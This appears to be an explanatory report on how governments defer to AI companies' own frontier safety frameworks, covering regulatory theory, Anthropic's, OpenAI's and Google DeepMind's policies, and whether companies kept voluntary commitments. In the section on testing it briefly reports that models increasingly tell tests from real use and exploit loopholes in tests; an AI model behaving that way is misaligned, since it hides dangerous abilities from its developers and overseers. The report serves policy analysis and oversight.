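# When governments defer to industry safety frameworks for advanced AI

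## What does it mean for a government to defer to an industry safety framework?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify them by how much computing power was used to train them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) instead defines them by danger, as highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon.

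Many companies that build such models have a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for severe risks and manage the ones it finds. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. Many rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies often don't explicitly state the threshold, so outsiders can only infer it from the planned response, such as restricted access or a delayed release.

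A government defers to an industry safety framework when it lets companies or private bodies decide what a safety rule requires. It can do this through law, for example with a statute that fines a company for breaking a rule the company wrote itself. The degree of deference depends on who writes the rule, who checks compliance, and who can change the rule.

One company can hold all three. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) identifies who governs each part of the approach to frontier risk that OpenAI published in 2023, and how. OpenAI teams governed most parts. Outside experts helped attack the models to find faults, and a board shared with Microsoft had a role in release decisions. OpenAI has since disbanded one of those teams, the Superalignment team, which worked to keep AI systems in line with human intentions.

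### One rule in seven forms

Whoever settles the details of a safety rule effectively writes it. For example, a rule might require testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before it is released, but leave nearly everything else open. The testers might ask the model textbook questions, or they might give a novice the model and a laboratory task. Somebody also has to decide how hard they should try to get around the model's refusals, what result is too dangerous, and whether a dangerous result stops the release or only means adding a filter.

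The table takes the rule through seven forms of deference, in rough order of legal force.

| Form | What becomes of the rule | Who could weaken it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | The company tests if it wants to | The company, without telling anyone | Nothing specific, though victims may sue after harm |
| Voluntary commitment | The company promises a government that it will test | The company, at some cost to its reputation | Public criticism |
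| Duty to publish a framework | The company must state how it approaches testing | The company, by publishing a weaker text | A penalty for not publishing, none for not testing |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | The company must run the tests it has described | The company, by amending the text first | A penalty for departing from the text in force |
| Code that serves as proof of compliance | The law requires the company to manage the risk, and testing as the code describes is an accepted way to show that it does | The code's drafters, with the authority that accepts the code | The company loses its ready-made proof and must show compliance another way or face penalties |
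| Private standard incorporated into law | The law cites a standards body's test method, and every developer must use it | The standards body, if later editions bind automatically; otherwise only the government | The penalties for breaking the law itself |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | An industry body writes the test rule for its members and inspects them | The industry body, within limits that its government supervisor sets | Discipline by the industry body, with the supervisor behind it |

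The best-known voluntary commitments are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023). Companies promised to test all major public releases of new models internally and externally, paying significant attention to whether a system lowers the barriers to developing biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text included no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

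A law may require a company to publish a safety framework, to follow it, or both, as the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does. If the law only requires publication, a company could state that it runs no biological tests and still comply. A duty to follow the framework makes the company's statements binding, which gives its lawyers a reason to write fewer and vaguer ones.

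Codes and standards are drafted outside the individual firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that providers in the European Union can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Anderljung and colleagues note that European product-safety law has relied on standards since the 1980s to supply technical specifications, such as what "sufficiently robust" means in practice.

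Penalties get stronger further down the table, but the government doesn't steadily gain control over the content. Control moves from one company to a group of companies, or to a body that includes them, and a public authority may have only a veto. Legal force also doesn't guarantee a demanding test, since a cautious company could promise more in a voluntary pledge than a standard incorporated into law would require.

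### Management-based regulation

Requiring a firm to have a plan, but letting the firm decide what goes in it, is a familiar technique in other fields. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is the standard analysis. It divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules tell the firm what equipment or steps to use. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures to control them. Management-based regulation is also called meta-regulation, or "regulation of self-regulation" (Coglianese, 2020, *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*).

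Food safety regulation is an example of this kind of deference. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to chart their production process, identify the hazards at each stage, and find the points where they could control them. For each point, the plant chooses its own limit, monitors readings, and writes down what it will do if one exceeds the limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, but the plant does not need the plan approved before it starts.

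Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits problems where the government can neither measure the result cheaply nor prescribe one technology, because firms differ or change quickly. Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They think AI's uses and failures vary too much for fixed design rules or uniform tests. They would require companies to document a system's uses, identify possible failures and keep monitoring it, and would let regulators or outside auditors see the results. They would also allow specific rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis-line details to a user who asks about self-harm.

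Whether a government should enforce the planning, the follow-through or both depends on what firms would do anyway, and Coglianese and Lazer set this out in a small model. Planning costs the firm *C*. After planning, the firm learns *M*, its own net payoff from carrying out the plan; beforehand it knows only the expected value, *E(M)*. The government can attach one expected penalty to not planning and another to planning and then doing nothing. Four cases follow:

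- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* and *M* is positive, the firm plans and acts out of self-interest, and voluntary guidelines may do.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the government needs only to make the firm look. Massachusetts built its toxics law on this theory. It required large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported acting on at least some of what they had found.
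- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then shelves the plan, so the penalty has to fall on inaction.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the government has to enforce both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Enforcing only the follow-through can discourage firms from planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected payoff, *E(M)*, is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

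Likewise, a company that must follow its own framework, and has committed in it to hold back any model that fails the biological-weapons test, has a reason to pick a test the model will pass. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a duty to implement needs at least some planning requirements alongside it, so that the regulator can see how the firm reached its conclusions. For frontier AI, the regulator would need access to the test design and raw results as well as the published policy.

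Early figures suggest that the approach works, but they are not strong evidence. After the food rules came in, *Salmonella* prevalence in the meat and poultry that the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Massachusetts firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and the state attributed part of the drop to its law. But many New England states without a comparable law also saw better-than-average falls in toxic emissions, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that none of these comparisons controls for other causes. Coglianese and Crum cite later research that also found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after hazard plans became compulsory.

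The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant it oversaw who could check whether the plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate.

### The arguments for and against deference

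Much of the case for deference is that the people who train a model know most about how it behaves and which safeguards are practical. They can also revise a test in weeks, whereas a legislature may need years, and Narayanan and colleagues observe that companies already release new capabilities faster than policymakers can react. A regulator that writes a rule too early may lock in the wrong requirement. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which would look sensible but achieve little because a model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Testing for dangerous capabilities was immature when governments first took an interest in it; the White House text of 2023 called it an open area of scientific inquiry. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to see their own organisation's rules as reasonable, and so to obey them.

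A shortage of public staff is a weaker argument for deferring to industry in AI than in the industries where the argument is best known. The US rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 facilities, and no agency could have approved that many plans in advance. There are perhaps one or two dozen frontier AI developers, so a government could read every one of their frameworks before it took effect. Canadian regulators approved fish processors' hazard plans in advance in much the same way, while US regulators, who had less money, did not. However, a government may lack staff who are able to judge the frameworks they read.

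Deference creates an obvious conflict of interest, because the company that profits from a release also decides what would make the release unsafe. Self-interest does encourage some caution, since a food company known for making people ill will not last long. But it is hard to trace an illness to one food plant, and it could be just as hard to trace an attack to help from one model. Coglianese and Lazer add that firms often have both the opportunity and the incentive to hide hazards that only their own experts can spot.

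Competition makes this worse. A company that spends two more months on biological testing loses two months of sales to its rivals, while the public shares the benefit of its caution without compensating the company. Even managers who would prefer a demanding test have reason to move towards the easiest one their competitors use. A rule that applies to every company removes this disadvantage, which is why some companies may want one.

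The remaining objection concerns a company's authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) discusses handing decisions to AI systems, but the administrative law it describes is also relevant to companies. When the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency must give its real reasons for its decisions, and it must generally let the public comment when it makes rules. A company that sets the acceptable level of biological risk in its own framework is bound by none of these requirements unless a statute says so, and voters cannot remove its board even though they will bear part of the risk.

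Both sides accept that companies know more than governments, but they disagree about whether a government that could not have written the rule can still judge it. The theory is less reassuring on this point than its use in AI policy might suggest. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that make it hard to prescribe a technology or a result also make it hard to define good management. Vague criteria let firms comply superficially and make it easier for them to gain influence over inspectors, a form of regulatory capture. Very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

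People inside the industry saw the limits of self-regulation early. *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step but "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" against the risks of frontier models. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or an employer's backing. The paper kept a role for companies in drafting the rules. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society, and the practices that worked could become standards and eventually law. The government would monitor companies through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, and would enforce the standards. For most purposes, a supervisory authority with the power to fine might be enough. For the highest-risk models, the paper considered a licence, which would require a company to get a public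 body's permission before releasing a model widely.

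## What do company safety frameworks promise, and who can change them?

A law that binds a company to its own framework can enforce only what the framework contains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared twelve companies' frameworks and counted how many included each of nine elements. One element is security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

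| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

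Every company had a process for changing its framework, while three of the twelve set no capability thresholds at all.

### From risk domain to release

Each company chooses which dangers its framework covers, and the framework requires no action on dangers left off the list. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR compared, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Meta lists only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list in February 2026 without explaining why.

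For each danger, most companies then set a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help people with low to medium resources do additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model that can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

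The fixed baselines in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds are useful because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, every increase might look small. But words such as "meaningful" and "severe" leave the company to decide how much help is too much.

The company then tests the model. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The problem is partly technical. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their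 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. At "High", OpenAI requires security controls during development and "robust and effective" safeguards before release. At "Critical", where a model could create a new kind of threat, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, named after the third of its AI Safety Levels. These include separate AI classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, special access for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and measures against the theft of model weights.

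The company must then decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI may release a "High" model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may conclude that risk across the industry is high and still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. In that case it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

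Anthropic's internal governance is meant to hold the company to these commitments. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. A trust with a role in Anthropic's governance may also request a review.

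### How much the texts commit a company to

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, tried to measure how substantial these promises are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk-management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The researchers scored twelve companies on every criterion, giving a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score.

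In their ideal framework, the company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then translates that limit into pairs of thresholds, one for test results and one for safeguards. If a test result reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. If the company cannot get the safeguards to that level, it pauses.

The twelve companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the companies were compared with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But the companies also lag behind practices already in use among them, which is harder to excuse. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%.

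Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

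The SaferAI researchers also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Such wording is hard to enforce, because a company that has promised only to consider pausing can keep its promise without pausing.

The study acknowledges that its scores have limits. They measure what companies have written down, which may not match what the companies do, and they record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A cautious company with a short document could therefore score below a careless one with a long document. The scoring also involves subjective judgement.

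### Who decides, and who can rewrite the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a risk that rivals' models already pose.

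The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day the text takes effect, so a change can take effect the same day it is published. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after issuing version 3.0.

The trust gives this process some independence. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public. But the trust cannot veto changes to the policy by itself.

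OpenAI's arrangements are similar. Under its framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, and OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, internal governance bodies judge whether the case for releasing a model that has reached a threshold is adequate. That framework also provides for yearly updates, but a yearly review does not give outsiders a chance to object before a change takes effect.

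All three companies have made some safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that relaxing the rule would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The SaferAI researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

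Anthropic's current policy works the other way round. It starts from a lower level of promised safeguards and adds to them in certain situations:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
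- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay if a careless rival is level with or ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

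### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels with matching safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions made the policy stricter in some ways and looser in others.

| Version | What became stricter | What became weaker |
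|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three; tests no longer fixed in advance; a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
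| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company; published safety goals; a new category for sabotage by AI | No commitment to pause; protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry; safeguards set for only one capability level ahead |
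| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; a narrower threshold for automated AI research |

In its public log of policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most. In version 2.0, it lengthened the testing interval because the old schedule had encouraged rushed work, and it dropped the fixed margin because the science could not support a precise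 figure. These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic itself assessed the risk from its lapses and then relaxed the rules.

Its reason for the insider exemption in version 2.2 was more specific. The biological threat it was concerned about involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

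Version 3.0 caused the most argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argued that total risk depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to *TIME*. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also gave a second reason, which was that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold when doing so can force a pause.

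Some critics objected to the loss of the pledge, and others to how Anthropic had presented it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post replied that the old policy was clearly worded as unconditional.

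The early versions support Karnofsky only in part. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many readers who took the pause commitment as binding.

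Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that the company would not follow, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But they also thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have warned governments in a way that a published report would not. In their view, Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, without waiting for rivals.

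They were also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal early. That may well be true, and a public target with a date is easier to check than a promise to use appropriate safeguards.

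### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its policy sets that threshold at either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

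Anthropic defines a doubling in the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A doubled rate would then mean roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

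These conditions leave a lot to judgement. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI, so the company has to estimate it. Anthropic also kept changing the definition. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July 2026, version 3.4 ruled out cases where overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

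*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through successive versions of Anthropic's share-sale filing. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November it wrote in the filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

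There is a good argument for counting expectations, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to spot one in time. In this case, it cautiously used its discretion to declare a threshold met early. But in its filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR, which had seen unpublished data, reported that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore could not check the decision, and they could not have checked a decision that the threshold had not been met either.

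Declaring the threshold met also required less of Anthropic than it might have under the older policy. Its plans at this point include ambitious security research, AI systems that scan logs of all critical AI development for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review, but not an automatic pause.

Some of the stronger commitments may not apply yet either. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead and the minimum requirement for outside review of heavily redacted reports both depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming any model that crossed it, and said it was still "evaluating the implications".

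## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their promises to governments, broken others, and kept some in form only, for instance by publishing a promised document with little in it. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company kept a promise, because the promise was vague or the company has not disclosed what it did.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises:

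- to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find faults, and to have outside experts do so too
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff
- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them
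- to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change, and to help the public understand the technology

Some of the commitments are easy to check. For example, anyone can look up whether a company pays for reports of faults in its AI systems. But the companies also promised "advancing privacy", "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what would count, and they did not say how much red-teaming would be enough.

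The July text also covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have released new models indefinitely without having to test them. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

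The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company would have done anyway.

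Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on security for model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and 100% in a table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report faults was also low, at 34%.

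Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the US government or red-teamed for all the risks on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure public disclosure, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights.

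The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company acted against it elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did reject some claims. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security faults, but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

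### The Seoul commitments

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give government testers access to their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In May 2024, 16 companies made new promises to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. These were easier to check because they included a deadline for each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text archived in AGORA, also says what the framework should contain. Companies would set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", explain how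 they would keep risks below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. They would also explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks.

By the deadline, ten of the 16 companies had not publicly met the commitment in full, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies. The group's list included Meta, xAI and Mistral. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. These grades depend on the group's own view of what a good framework contains, so whether a company published a framework at all is more informative than its grade.

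Four more companies joined after Seoul. The table shows where all 20 stood by December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks.

| What the company had published | Signed at Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | None |
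| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM and Samsung kept the promise in form at most, because IBM's summary was not a framework for severe risks and Samsung's framework covered only on-device AI. xAI also kept it only in form at first. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, then missed its own 10 May deadline for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). It published a fuller framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

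Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework by June 2026, two years after signing the Seoul commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This breaks their promise on any reading, but the Seoul text contains no penalty for doing so.

The promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The Seoul text says that companies' approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain why it had removed its commitment to pause. But although the text lets companies change how they meet the commitments, it is doubtful that it lets them abandon one.

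### Pledges by Chinese companies

Many of China's largest AI developers did not sign the Seoul commitments but made promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up ways of managing security flaws. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to better assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

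Outsiders have little evidence on whether the companies kept these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. Chinese rules already required a security assessment before the release of many public AI services, so a company that assesses its models may be obeying the law rather than keeping a voluntary promise. However, the legal assessments deal mainly with content and security, not catastrophic risks.

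### Late and missing safety reports

The best-documented lapse is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this appeared to break three sets of promises. Google had promised the White House it would publish safety reports on major new models, and the Trump administration's repeal of President Biden's AI order had not cancelled that pledge. Google had also agreed to similar reporting under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, and again at the AI Seoul Summit.

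Google first replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The head of product for Gemini then said that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the production version launched. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it published details of specific tests, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

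In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay a breach of trust. They also objected that Google would not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after release, and it named three private testers.

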